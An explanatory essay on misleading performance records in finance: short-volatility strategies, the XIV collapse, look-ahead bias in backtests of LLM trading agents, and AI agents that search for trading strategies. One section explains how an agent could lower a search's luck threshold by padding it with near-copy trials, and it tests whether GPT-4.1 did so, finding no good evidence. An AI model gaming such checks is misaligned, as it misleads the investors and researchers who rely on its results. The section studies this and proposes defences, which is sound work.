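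Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, simulated a fund of this kind and called it Capital Decimation Partners. It sells put options on the S&P 500. A put pays its owner if the index is below a set level on a set date, and the seller keeps the price of the put either way. Lo's fund sold puts that would pay out only if the index fell by more than about 7% within three months. The simulation used actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999:

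| | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Monthly standard deviation | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Losing months, out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Annual Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |

Over eight years, a Sharpe ratio of 1.94 gives a t-statistic of 5.5, high enough to pass a Bonferroni correction for a million trials.

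The simulated fund makes no forecasts. In December 1991, with the index at 387, it sold 2,300 put contracts, which would pay out if the index was below 360 in March, and collected about $1.06 million. By mid-January the index had risen, the puts had lost most of their value, and the fund had made 8.1% on its $10 million of capital. But if the index had dropped 19% by March, these puts alone would have wiped out the fund. In October 1987, four years before the simulation begins, the index had fallen slightly more than that in one day.

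The fund's worst months were August and September 1998, when it lost 18.3% and 16.2%. It then gained 27.0% in October and 22.8% in November. Lo says that without a large injection of new money, the fund would almost certainly have closed before the rebound. In the simulation, about 70% of the fund's final value comes from gains made after September 1998.

Selling puts is not always a bad investment. Reinsurance companies also sell cover against disasters, but they know the risk and hold reserves for it. Lo objects that clients might pay hedge fund fees for a mechanical rule without realizing what they could lose.

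### The chance of ten clean years

Suppose a fund beats the market by 2% each year but has a 2% chance each year of losing everything. On average it earns almost exactly what the market does, because 0.98 × 1.02 is 0.9996. It has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of surviving ten years and a 67% chance of surviving 20. The chance that it has collapsed doesn't pass 50% until year 35.

A clean record is therefore weak evidence of skill. If half of the managers offering this return have skill and never fail, and the other half are making the bet, then 45% of those still in business after ten clean years are making the bet.

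A client also cannot use the fund's history to measure the danger. By Lo's formula, estimating a yearly probability of 5% with a standard error of one percentage point takes 475 years of data, and estimating a probability of 2% with the same standard error takes 196 years.

### Why fees cannot separate skilled managers from mimics

Clients might try to discourage such bets by changing how they pay managers. In *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, Foster and Young (2010) show that no payment scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones using returns alone. They also find that unskilled managers can capture a sizable part of the fees meant for skilled ones, even if clients postpone payment, reclaim bonuses after losses or impose penalties.

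The 2% bet shows why. A skilled manager runs a $100 million fund, beats the market by 2% every year, and receives a fifth of the extra return. Ignoring growth in the fund, she earns $400,000 a year, or $4 million over ten years. A mimic who makes the bet has the same returns until the bet fails, and earns $3.6 million in fees on average. If clients withhold all fees until the end of year ten and pay nothing after a collapse, the mimic still averages $3.3 million.

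Clients could also demand a deposit that the manager forfeits if the fund collapses. The mimic loses the deposit 18% of the time and earns $4 million the other 82%, so the deposit must be about $18 million to make the bet unprofitable. But a skilled manager would have to post the same deposit. Even if it earns the market return, she gives up the extra 2% a year she could have earned by investing the money herself. Over the ten years that comes to $3.9 million, nearly all of her fee. If the deposit is just large enough for the mimic to break even on average, the return the skilled manager gives up equals her whole fee, however large the fee is and however long the contract lasts.

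Letting managers keep the deposit in their own funds removes this cost, but it also removes most of the deterrent. The mimic's money is then in the same nearly fair bet as her clients', so on average she loses almost nothing on it and still collects fees. Sharing losses this way discourages her only if she dislikes risk, and she may be able to cancel her share of the loss by privately buying insurance against the same event. *Portfolio Performance and Agency* argues more generally that performance fees need trading restrictions, because managers can otherwise undo the incentives.

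This argument assumes that clients see only returns, that the mimic can bet large sums at close to fair odds, and that she cares only about her average profit. Many real managers would fear ruin or disgrace, so a smaller deposit would stop some of them. Clients can also look beyond returns by asking to see what the fund owns.

### Does it help to see the positions?

Foster and Young conclude that postponing or reclaiming bonuses will not stop this behavior unless clients can also see managers' positions and strategies. But seeing positions alone may not be enough. Lo invented a second fund, Capital Decimation Partners II, that holds only shares and cash or borrowed money. It starts with 7,057 shares of one company at $40. Three weeks later, at $36.50, it has 33,013 shares, and when the price later reaches $41.25, it has only 2,441.

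The trades imitate the profits and losses of selling puts that pay out below $25. If the share price collapses, the fund keeps buying on the way down. A client would probably mistake this for ordinary bargain hunting, and would have little chance of noticing it when looking at 500 such holdings at once.

Lo therefore wants funds to disclose measures of risk, from which clients could learn more than from a list of holdings, without the fund giving away its strategy. Clients can also restrict what a manager may trade. In *Delegated Asset Management, Investment Mandates, and Capital Immobility*, He and Xiong (2008) suggest that institutions often confine a manager to a single market partly because access to bets with rare large losses in other markets would make it harder to give the manager good incentives. This restriction would not stop the second fund, which trades only ordinary shares.

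### A measure that managers cannot manipulate

This kind of strategy scores well on the Sharpe ratio. In *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) worked out that an unskilled manager can get the highest expected ratio by selling puts and also calls, which are options that pay out when prices rise above a set level. She earns steady premiums, gives up the largest gains, and occasionally suffers a very large loss.

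Giving up large gains helps the Sharpe ratio because the standard deviation counts unusually good returns as risk. To show how much this matters, Goetzmann and colleagues imagine an analyst who always knows which companies in an industry will do best over the next year. She makes money every year, typically averaging about 64% in an industry, but her Sharpe ratio across all industries is only 4.26.

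They also describe Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that boasted of the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry in 1998. According to a newspaper report they cite, its manager said he could guarantee 1–2% a month in flat or rising markets, and that the fund would lose money only if the shares concerned fell by more than 30%. Its record appears to have come partly from selling puts. One client, the Art Institute of Chicago, lost nearly $43 million.

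*Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007) shows that, under certain conditions, there is a performance measure that managers cannot manipulate. It resembles an average of power utility, a formula economists use to describe how much an investor values each outcome. One version divides the fund's growth each year by the growth of a risk-free investment, raises the result to the power −2, averages over the years, and raises that average to the power −1/2.

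Suppose a fund beats the risk-free investment by 2% in 49 years out of 50 and falls 90% behind it in the other. Its average advantage is slightly positive, at 0.16% a year. The measure gives

((49 × 1.02⁻² + 0.1⁻²) ÷ 50)^(−½) = 0.58,

which is the score of a fund that falls 42% behind every year.

Under this formula, a large loss lowers the score by more than an equal gain raises it, so an unskilled manager cannot expect to improve her score by accepting the risk of a rare disaster in return for fairly priced premiums. Each year also counts separately, whereas under the Sharpe ratio, Goetzmann and colleagues found that a manager who has done badly so far should borrow more to raise her score. The formula's power has to match the reward the market offers for taking risk. Otherwise, a manager could raise her score just by owning more or less of the index.

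The measure protects clients only on average across possible outcomes, and each client sees only one outcome. If the 2% bet survives for ten years, as it does 82% of the time, the mimic gets the same score as a skilled manager with the same returns. Clients also cannot deter mimics by tying pay to the measure, because it can give a fund that loses everything a score of minus infinity, and the matching fine would be infinite and impossible to collect.

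### The collapse of XIV

XIV was an exchange-traded note, a security issued by the bank Credit Suisse that anyone could buy like a share. Investors used it to bet that the stock market would stay calm. Its value was tied to the VIX, an index of the volatility that option prices imply over the next month. Traders can't buy the VIX itself but can trade futures on it, and XIV moved each day by the opposite of the percentage change in an index of these futures.

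Selling VIX futures usually made money even when the VIX didn't move. On October 20, 2017, the VIX was at 9.97 and the November future traded at 11.32, so someone who sold the future would make 12% in 26 days if the VIX stayed where it was. XIV, an exchange-traded product that bet against VIX futures, gained more than 181% in 2017, according to *Historic Vol Spike Rattles 2 Inverse VIX ETPs* (2018).

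The risk was partly visible beforehand. *This fund returned over 100% year-to-date. I'm still not buying it!* (2017), a post on the personal finance blog Early Retirement Now, pointed out that XIV had risen 1,079% since November 2010 but had fallen by about 70% twice. Its Sharpe ratio was 0.65, lower than the S&P 500's over the same period. Over less than seven years, that gives a t-statistic of 1.7, which would fail the conventional test even for a single trial. XIV's prospectus also warned that its long-term expected value was zero. Many buyers presumably looked at the total return, or planned to sell before anything went wrong.

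On Monday, February 5, 2018, the S&P 500 fell by about 4%. Roy (2018), in *Inverse VIX ETN Shuts Down*, reports that XIV's value dropped from $115.55 on Friday to $4.22 on Monday, a loss of 96%. Its worst one-day loss before then was 24%, according to a passage quoted in the blog's comments.

Much of the loss came from how such products work. A product with $100 of assets that bets against VIX futures starts the day with $100 of futures sold short. If futures rise 10%, its assets fall to $90 and its short position grows to $110, so it has to buy $20 of futures to make the two equal again. A product that promises twice the daily gain on the futures also has to buy $20 for each $100 of assets. These purchases push futures prices up further, which forces more buying.

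*The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (Bank for International Settlements, 2018) describes this loop. Other traders knew the products would have to buy late in the day, so they began bidding up prices at about 3:30 p.m. At 4:08 p.m., about a quarter of the VIX futures market changed hands within a minute.

In *Set Capital LLC v. Credit Suisse Group AG* (2021), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit summarizes investors' claims against the bank. They say a 4% fall in the S&P 500 would normally raise VIX futures by 15–25%, but the futures nearly doubled because Credit Suisse was buying them to protect itself. They put their losses at $1.8 billion and accuse the bank of deliberately causing the collapse. The court let the manipulation claim proceed without deciding whether it was true. Bloomberg Law's *Credit Suisse Volatility Index Investors Get Added Class Status* (2025) reports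 that a judge has since allowed investors to pursue that claim as a group.

A longer history would have given a stronger warning. In the comments on the blog post, its author mentions a simulation of XIV back to 2004 that fell 90% in 2007–2008. Even that simulation could not have shown how quickly XIV would collapse, because in 2008 there was no large group of products that all had to buy at the same time. The CFA Institute's *Volmageddon and the Failure of Short Volatility Products* attributes the collapse to this forced buying combined with the products' large share of the futures market.

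### Finding such strategies by accident

Rare, large losses can disguise luck as skill, as *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* notes, even when nobody means to deceive.

Suppose a pension fund considers 200 strategies with ten-year records. Half have real merit and beat the market by 2% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 5%. The other half make the 2% bet. A good strategy has a 66% chance of beating the market in any one year, but only a 1.5% chance of doing so ten years in a row. If the fund keeps only the strategies that beat the market every year, it will keep about 82 of the bets and one or two of the good strategies.

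Everyone involved could be honest. The designers might believe their strategies work, and the pension fund might think it is being careful. Goetzmann and colleagues suggest that steady gains followed by crashes may be common wherever investors reward managers for high Sharpe ratios.

Even a program that tests only rules for trading shares, not options, can find one that buys more whenever the price falls, as Lo's second fund did. The rule would look excellent in a sample where prices always recovered.

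Checking people's motives would not catch such a rule. But a researcher who finds one in her own search, unlike a client whose manager is hiding something, has the rule itself and can run it on invented prices that fall by half and never recover.

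## Can an AI model be tested on a past it has already read about?

A large language model usually contains information about the years used to test it, whereas a moving-average rule contains none unless its designer put some there. Developers train the model on enormous amounts of text, which shapes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. Its knowledge cutoff is the date after which that text contains little or nothing. Suppose an investor takes a model with a cutoff in October 2023, gives it only the news and prices available on February 3, 2020, and asks whether to sell shares. The inputs include nothing about the crash that began later that month, but the model's training text probably included thousands of articles about it.

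Look-ahead bias of this kind is inside the model, so a researcher cannot remove it by cleaning the data feed. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, gives an example of ordinary look-ahead bias, which cleaning does remove. Wang tested a simple rule that bought a share for one day after good news about earnings or the company's outlook and sold it short after bad news. When Wang matched headlines from 2026 to prices by calendar date, the rule earned 32 basis points a trade, because a headline published at 16:05 counted as known at the 16:00 close. The rule lost 6.7 basis points a trade when Wang released each headline at its actual minute and traded at the next opening price.

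The bias inside the model can also affect tasks that don't look like forecasting. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, give the example of judging the tone of a 2007 housing article. A model trained only on earlier text might call the article optimistic, while one trained on accounts of the 2008 crisis might call it negative. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, describe an experiment in which a model listed COVID-19 among the risks in company earnings calls from 2019.

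### What GPT-4o recalled

Lopez-Lira and his co-authors asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a cutoff in October 2023, for past market figures, giving it only the name of the index and the date. These are the results for the S&P 500:

| | January 1990 to September 2023 | October 2023 to February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the daily closing level | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| Correct direction of the daily change | 81% | 46% |
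| Correct direction of the monthly return | 85% | 42% |
| Average error in the monthly return | 3.4% | 3.2% |

The last two figures for the later period cover only 12 months because GPT-4o gave no usable answer for the other five. GPT-4o usually got the direction of monthly returns right for months before the cutoff, but it estimated their size no more accurately than for months after the cutoff.

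Remembering only the direction of past returns would be enough for a model to make a backtest worthless. If monthly returns follow a bell curve centred on zero, an investor who bets on the right direction in 85% of months, regardless of the size of the return, has a Sharpe ratio of about 2.3. Over almost 34 years, that gives a t-statistic above 13, which would pass any correction for the number of trials.

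Recall varied by company. GPT-4o gave the right direction for 99% of Meta's monthly price changes but only 73% of Apple's. Apple's figure rose to 84% when the researchers also supplied its prices for the previous two months. A model that fails one recall test may therefore still produce the answer in response to a trading prompt, which usually contains more clues.

### Profit Mirage

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, looked for the effect in trading results by testing five published trading agents, programs that repeatedly show a language model market data and carry out its orders. All five used GPT-4o and traded companies in the Nasdaq-100 index. The first test covered April to September 2021, before the model's cutoff, and the second covered July to December 2024, after it. The market rose by 13.8% in the first period and 13.4% in the second, but the agents' Sharpe ratios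 were 51% to 62% lower in the second period than in the first.

Memory would produce such a fall, but luck could too. The standard error of a Sharpe ratio over six months is about 1.4, so the difference between two six-month ratios has a standard error of about 2. A fall from 2 to 1 would be only half a standard error. The agreement between the five agents adds little evidence, because they used the same model and traded the same companies in the same months. The market may also have suited the agents less in 2024, even though it rose by the same amount.

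The paper's later experiment doesn't fit its claim that returns collapse to a "statistical zero" after the cutoff. From July 2024 to June 2025, TradingAgents, one of the five, earned more than buying and holding on all six assets tested. On Nvidia shares, it returned 59%, against 28% for buying and holding. One year on six assets cannot establish skill, but one would not expect these results from an agent that relied entirely on memory.

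In another test, Li, Zeng and their colleagues altered the agents' inputs, for instance by removing news events or replacing prices with random walks. Between 69% and 82% of the predictions stayed the same. The inputs evidently had little effect on the predictions, but a fixed opinion that Nvidia is a good company would produce this result just as well as a memory of its share price.

### Separating memory from a change in the market

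Comparing a model's results before and after its training cutoff is not enough to measure memory. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) scored five leading models only on forecasting questions whose answers became known after the models' cutoffs. None could have memorized an answer, yet four did better on the earlier questions by enough to fail the usual check for memory. Training text covers the months just before the cutoff well, but that knowledge gradually goes out of date, so later questions are harder.

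One solution is to compare the model with a second one that could not have memorized either period. Suppose an agent's Sharpe ratio falls by 1.0 between 2021 and 2024, but falls by only 0.7 when the same agent runs on a model whose training data ends in 2020. Memory then accounts for 0.3 of the fall, provided that both models would otherwise have declined equally. If the older model is too weak to benefit from good conditions in 2021, its ratio will fall too little and the comparison will overstate the effect of memory.

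Another solution is to look for a sudden drop at the cutoff, since knowledge goes out of date gradually but memorized answers stop there. With these methods, Zhang and Stadie found a clear sign of memorization at the cutoff in only one case. They found no significant effect at the cutoffs they tested for five models that had looked suspicious in the simple comparison.

Their calculations also show that even a partial memory can distort a score badly. Suppose a model with no memory of an event would give it a 40% chance, but a partial memory moves the forecast halfway to the correct answer, to 70%. If the event happened, the squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.09, which is 75% of the reduction that perfect recall would give.

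### Does the memory affect trading?

Several studies have found that the bias is small, at least for some tasks. Ren and colleagues report in their survey that when Glasserman and Lin used GPT-3.5 to judge headlines from its training period, removing the company names increased the simulated returns. The model's general associations with a company had reduced returns more than its memory of later events had raised them. The survey also cites a study that found only a modest bias in predicting next-day returns from news.

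Wang found that GPT-5.6 Luna had strong recall of past share price moves, but that this recall did not improve its forecasts. When Wang supplied no data, the model's answers about how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022 had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, compared with 0.25 for periods after its cutoff. But when Wang gave the model market data and asked for a forecast, adding the real company names and dates did not improve the forecasts. A different prompt might still have led the model to use what it remembered.

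*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) uses a model's answer probabilities to estimate how likely it is to recall each outcome, then tests whether its forecasts work better when recall is more likely. Ren and colleagues report that they did, but only for outcomes before the model's training cutoff. The test detects lookahead bias but doesn't correct the returns for it.

### Hiding the names or telling the model to forget

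Replacing names and dates with labels often fails to hide a company's identity from a model because other details reveal it. Lopez-Lira and his co-authors removed names, numbers, places and dates from the opening statements of earnings calls. GPT-4o still identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. It also identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the correct quarter of 2018 from a passage about production delays and design centers. Hiding more details would eventually prevent this, but it would also remove information needed to make a forecast without relying on memory.

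Telling a model to ignore later information works no better. When the researchers told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and say whether US economic growth in each quarter would exceed 2.5%, it was right for 97.6% of quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of those afterwards. Even a fall in accuracy would have been weak evidence that the model had ignored what it knew, because it might have been imitating a less well-informed forecaster.

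### Subtracting the memory

FinCAD, a method from Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, tries to remove the memory while the model is answering. A language model gives every possible next word a score and favours words with high scores. FinCAD calculates these scores twice, once with the financial data and once without them, using a prompt designed to bring out what the model remembers about that company and date. It then combines them:

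adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory.

Suppose the scores with data are 2 for "buy" and 1 for "sell", which gives "buy" a 73% chance if these are the only options. The scores from memory are 3 and 0. With α = 0.5, both adjusted scores are 1.5, so the preference for buying disappears. FinCAD sets α separately for each company and date, making it larger when the model is more confident than usual about that company, which may be a sign that it remembers the outcome.

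Li, Wang and Ma tested FinCAD on five large US companies. For one model, Qwen2.5-14B, it lowered simulated returns for 2010–2020 by an average of 45%, and by 78% for Nvidia. It hardly changed the results for 2025, which was after the cutoff. The researchers also ranked 11 models by their Sharpe ratios on an S&P 500 fund in 2010–2020 and compared that ranking with the one for 2025. The rank correlation was 0.78 without correction and 0.85 with FinCAD. Hiding names lowered it to 0.55, and stronger instructions to ignore the future lowered it to 0.48.

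It is hard to tell how much of the returns FinCAD removed came from memory. Only two of the ten uncorrected 2010–2020 backtests for Qwen2.5-14B and Phi-4 made more money than buying and holding the same share, and an agent making good use of accurate memories should have done so more often. The correction may have lowered returns partly by reducing the agents' holdings of shares that rose enormously. Li, Wang and Ma acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of memory and reasoning on returns, and that some memory may remain after the correction. They tested only models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The method also needs the word scores, so it does not work with a service that returns only text.

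### Models with an earlier cutoff

Researchers can also train models only on text written before the test period. Ren and colleagues describe ChronoGPT-Instruct, a series with a separate model for each year. A strategy based on these models had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two unrestricted models. If the 0.95 is free of look-ahead bias, at least 54% to 62% of the unrestricted models' apparent success was genuine. The share could be higher, because the date-limited models may have done worse for other reasons, such as having less training text.

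Training a model only on text from before the test period is the cleanest way to use old data, but it tests a different model from the one an investor would use today. A model trained only on text from before 2008 cannot show how well a 2026 model would have handled the financial crisis, because the newer model differs in its abilities as well as its training data.

### Testing only after the cutoff

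An investor who wants to test a current model on a past it has not read about can use only data from after its cutoff, which cover a short period. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 has a stated cutoff of July 2025, and Claude Haiku 5.5 has one of June 2026. Wang's data end on November 11, 2026, which leaves only about 94 trading days after the newer model's cutoff. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 needs four years of data for even odds of reaching a t-statistic of 2, and an investor who kept upgrading would replace the model several times in those four years.

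Stated cutoffs are also approximate. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which the actual cutoffs of 2026 models were three to six months earlier than their vendors said. This error doesn't harm a backtest, because it only lengthens the clean period. A bigger problem is that vendors update the models they host, so the version an investor tested may not be the version that later trades.

Some researchers run a long backtest on data from before the cutoff and use a short period after it as a secondary check. Lopez-Lira and his co-authors argue against this because similar results in both periods do not rule out a lot of memorization when the later sample is small, and a later sample large enough to be informative should be the main test.

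### A benchmark without look-ahead in the data

Wang's benchmark, published in November 2026, lets agents trade 56 large US companies in three periods, with each headline appearing only after the minute of its publication. The agents decide every fifth trading day, and their orders go through at the next day's opening price, with costs. Wang tested six models from four vendors in 91 runs, some with real names and some with names and dates hidden. These are the returns with names hidden:

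| | 2020, crash and rebound | 2022, falling market | January to November 2026, rising market |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 fund | +17.2% | −18.6% | +12.1% |
| Six models, lowest to highest average | +0.9% to +25.4% | −8.4% to +1.4% | −0.6% to +8.1% |
| Simple trend-following rule | +67.4% | −5.9% | +19.0% |

All six models beat the fund in 2022, mainly because they kept more than half their money in cash. To separate the effect of such choices from stock-picking skill, Wang calculated how much of each return came from exposure to the whole market and to three styles: small companies, growth companies and recent winners. In the median run, these exposures accounted for 78% of the return's components by size. Alpha, the return left over, averaged −2.3% a year, with a 95% range from −4.7% to +0.1%, and was not statistically significant in any run.

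A single run could easily have failed to show real skill, since its alpha had a standard error of about 7 percentage points a year. The average over all the runs is better evidence, and so is a comparison with random trades. Wang replaced the stock in each trade with a random one from the same sector on the same day. The agents' actual trades ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where 50 would mean no skill. In further runs with two of the models, removing the headlines did not measurably change the returns.

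The benchmark keeps future information out of the data but not out of the models, whose training cutoffs are all after 2022. Their memories don't seem to have helped. An agent acting on its memory of 2020 would have held few shares at the market's peak in February and many at its low in March. On average, the agents had 69% of their money in shares at the peak and 14% at the low, and they bought back only after much of the rebound.

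These results come from small and mid-size models given a general prompt and public information. They don't rule out an advantage for stronger models, agents with private data, or agents that trade smaller companies, whose prices react to news more slowly. The 56 companies are among today's largest, which helps explain why holding all of them in equal amounts earned 40% in 2020.

### Live contests

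A live contest avoids look-ahead in both the data and the model because the outcomes haven't happened yet. In LiveTradeBench, AI-Trader and Agent Market Arena, language models trade on prices and news as they arrive. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) applies the same idea to economic statistics by collecting each forecast before the official figure comes out.

LiveTradeBench ran for 50 days. Even if all 50 were trading days, an entrant would have needed a Sharpe ratio of about 4.5 to reach a t-statistic of 2:

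| Test | Length | Standard error of the Sharpe ratio | Ratio needed for a t-statistic of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveTradeBench | 50 days | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 after its cutoff, in Wang's data | 94 days | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| *Profit Mirage*, later period | 6 months | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Wang's full 2026 period | 217 days | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The winner of a contest may have won by chance. If ten agents with no skill traded independently for 50 days, we would expect the best to have a Sharpe ratio of about 3.5. Real entrants are not independent, because most own shares in the same market, so the winner may be the one that held the most shares while prices rose.

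Chance also affects the results of a single model. In Wang's benchmark, a random seed set the labels that replaced company names in the hidden-name runs. Two runs of the same model that differed only in this seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models in 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. A contest that enters each model once therefore cannot rank most of them reliably, and nobody can rerun it with another seed or add a model released later. Fifty days are enough to tell whether an agent places valid orders, how often it trades and roughly how volatile its portfolio is, but not whether it can beat the market.

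## What happens when AI agents search for trading strategies?

A language model can run a whole search for trading strategies by itself. It proposes a rule, a program backtests the rule, and the model reads the result and proposes another. In *Can a search hold its own bar?*, Gençay (2026) paid about $1.80 for a search of a hundred strategies with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and $6.80 for one with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. At those prices, almost anyone can afford enough trials to find an impressive backtest by luck.

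Eray Gençay, an independent researcher in Germany, published two detailed studies of such searches in August and November 2026. Both use his own software and much of the same data, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

### One search, 102 trials

In the August study, *What survives honest evaluation?*, GPT-4.1 searched for strategies for trading shares in about 450 large US companies. It assembled each strategy from a menu of approved parts, such as a share's return over the past 252 days, and could not write its own code. Every candidate went into the trial ledger. The agent saw results only for 2017–2021, and Gençay kept 2022–2025 for a final test.

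| | Sharpe ratio, 2017–2021 | Sharpe ratio, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's best strategy | 1.69 | 0.18 |
| All shares in equal amounts | 1.15 | 0.60 |
| S&P 500 fund | 0.98 | 0.67 |

The agent's best strategy bet against recent price moves, using trading volume as a second signal. Its Sharpe ratio of 1.69 exceeded the threshold for luck, 1.21 after 102 trials, but its deflated Sharpe ratio was 86%, below the usual 95%. On four years of new data, the 95% interval for its Sharpe ratio runs from about −0.80 to 1.14, which is too wide to tell whether the strategy is good or worthless.

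The estimated probability of backtest overfitting was only 1%, because the winner was competing mostly against candidates that lost money.

In the same test, GPT-4.1 tried 22 combinations of signals and Claude Sonnet 5 tried 39. Claude Sonnet 5's best strategy had a ratio of 0.44 in the first period and −0.33 in the second.

Gençay also ran five shorter searches with GPT-4.1, each with 18 trials. All five produced the same type of strategy, which trades on breakouts in volatility. The five strategies all made money in 2022–2025, with Sharpe ratios from 0.59 to 0.70, but none passed the test because their deflated Sharpe ratios were between 15% and 29%. The test may have rejected something useful, though three of the five strategies were nearly identical, so their profits are much weaker evidence than five separate successes would be.

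An investment can pass the final test if there is enough data. On 39 exchange-traded funds, with 2017–2025 held out, the intervals for an S&P 500 fund and for an equal mix of all 39 were entirely above zero. The agent's best strategy fell from 0.37 to −0.23. A portfolio with random weights made 23% over the same nine years, so a profit on later data is weak evidence of skill by itself.

### A leak that passes every test

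Gençay also planted a strategy that used the next day's returns. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the first period and 51.5 in the second, and its deflated Sharpe ratio was 100%. Correcting for the number of trials did not expose the strategy because its returns did not depend on luck. Testing it on the held-out years did not expose it either, because it used future returns in those years too.

Anyone would suspect a ratio of 35, but a weaker leak might produce a ratio of 2 and look like skill. *Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes a weaker leak in a similar project by another independent researcher. Of 138 rules for betting on Bitcoin's price on the prediction market Kalshi, only one passed, and it used trading volume from the same period it was predicting.

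Gençay's software prevents this kind of leak by not offering the agent signals that contain future data. It cannot remove what the model learned from its training text, which presumably covers most of the test years. That information should have helped the agents, so it does not explain why the strategies failed.

### Moving the correction inside the search

In the August study, Gençay corrected for the number of trials after each search had ended. In the November study, the program recalculates the luck threshold after every trial and accepts a strategy only if it beats both the threshold and the best result so far. At the end, the program checks the winning strategy again and, if it fails, reports that it found nothing.

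Gençay fixed the rules in advance and ran 53 searches with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, most of them with about a hundred trials. Of the 37 searches with the check, 36 reported no certifiable discovery. All 16 without it reported a strategy, but the program allowed no other result, so we can't infer anything about the agents from this figure.

Most strategies from the 16 unchecked searches did badly afterwards. For US shares, the median later Sharpe ratio was −0.22 with GPT-4.1 and 0.38 with Claude Sonnet 5. The one strategy that passed the check had a later ratio of 0.58, with an interval from −0.29 to 1.54. None of the 53 searches selected a strategy whose later ratio was distinguishable from zero.

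The check rejected more searches than its formula alone would predict. If the trials were independent and averaged zero, the best one would pass the threshold by luck in about 43% of searches, but only one search in 37 passed. One likely reason is that the agents kept proposing similar strategies. By one of Gençay's measures, a hundred trials contained only six to eight independent patterns of returns. Trading costs probably contributed too, because they push the average worthless strategy below the zero average that the threshold assumes.

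Gençay also tested a rule that ends the search once the threshold has matched or exceeded the best result for three trials in a row. These searches stopped after eight or nine trials and cost about 10 cents each. Like the full searches, they produced no strategy to report, but they used about a twelfth as many trials. The rule would be a poor choice if good strategies were rare, because a search could stop before finding one.

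### How near-copies lower the threshold

When the threshold depends on the search's own trials, an agent can lower it by adding trials with average results. Each one reduces the spread of the Sharpe ratios, which lowers the threshold more than the larger number of trials raises it.

Suppose an agent has run 30 trials and their ratios have a spread of 0.4. The factor for 30 trials is 2.07, so the threshold is 0.4 × 2.07, or 0.83. The agent then adds 30 slight variations of one strategy, all with exactly the average ratio. The factor rises to 2.35, but the spread falls to 0.28, so the threshold drops to 0.66. A strategy with a ratio of 0.75 would have failed before and now passes, although there is no new evidence about it.

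Gençay derived this effect mathematically for a trial that lands exactly on the average. Adding one to *N* existing trials changes the threshold by a proportion of about

−(1 ÷ 2*N*) × (1 − 1 ÷ ln *N*),

which is negative for any *N* above 2.7. At a hundred trials, each average result lowers the threshold by about 0.4%. Results up to roughly one standard deviation from the average also tend to lower it, and only unusually good or bad ones raise it.

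He proposed two defences. A variance floor stops the calculation from using a spread below a preset minimum, in this case about 0.35. A high-water mark never lets the threshold fall below its previous peak. To test them, he took 12 recorded searches and used a script to insert 30 near-copies with close to average results after the 30th trial:

| Type of threshold | Worked example, before and after 30 average trials | Median change in the 12 recorded searches |
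|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.83 → 0.66 | −0.178 |
| Variance floor | 0.83 → 0.81 | −0.054 |
| High-water mark | 0.83 → 0.83 | no fall |

With no defence, the program accepted a new strategy after the inserted copies in four of the 12 searches, compared with one when it used either defence.

The floor has no effect until the spread falls to it, so an agent whose trials vary widely can still lower the threshold a good deal. The high-water mark keeps the threshold from falling, but a few extreme early results can then raise it permanently. The high-water mark also gives an agent that already has a promising strategy a reason to avoid unusual ideas, because an extreme result could raise the threshold above that strategy's result.

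If the program used the effective number of trials instead of the full count, matters would get worse, because near-copies would reduce both the spread and the count. Gençay therefore kept the full count and calculated the effective number only after each search.

### Did the agents exploit it?

The experiment with inserted copies shows that the method works, but it used a script rather than an agent. To see whether agents would do the same, Gençay showed GPT-4.1 the current threshold in some searches and counted near-copies, defined as candidates whose returns correlated at 0.95 or higher with an earlier candidate's.

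When GPT-4.1 could see a threshold that was able to fall, 69% of its candidates were near-copies, compared with 65% when it saw only the ordinary results and 64% with the high-water mark in place. We would expect this pattern if the agent were exploiting the threshold, but each figure comes from only three searches. Even if every candidate were independent, the four-point gap between 69% and 65% would be only about one standard error. The gap also shrinks to one point or less if the correlation required to count as a near-copy is 0.90 or 0.99.

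GPT-4.1 therefore produced many near-copies whether or not they helped it, and there is no good evidence that it added them to lower the threshold. Claude Sonnet 5 produced fewer, about 44%. A stronger model, or one trained on whether its strategies passed, might behave differently.

### How researchers usually test trading agents

*Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of trading agents from 2022 to 2026. Sixteen had experiments for which a correction for selection was relevant, and the reviewers found no such correction in any of the 16. They chose the studies to cover different designs, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common this omission is across the field.

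Many of the studies repeated their experiments, but running the same agent five times on the same prices shows how much its decisions vary, not whether the researchers picked a lucky design. FinMem reports five trials of a trading agent with a memory of past news and trades, but the agent's risk setting had been chosen based on its return in the test period.

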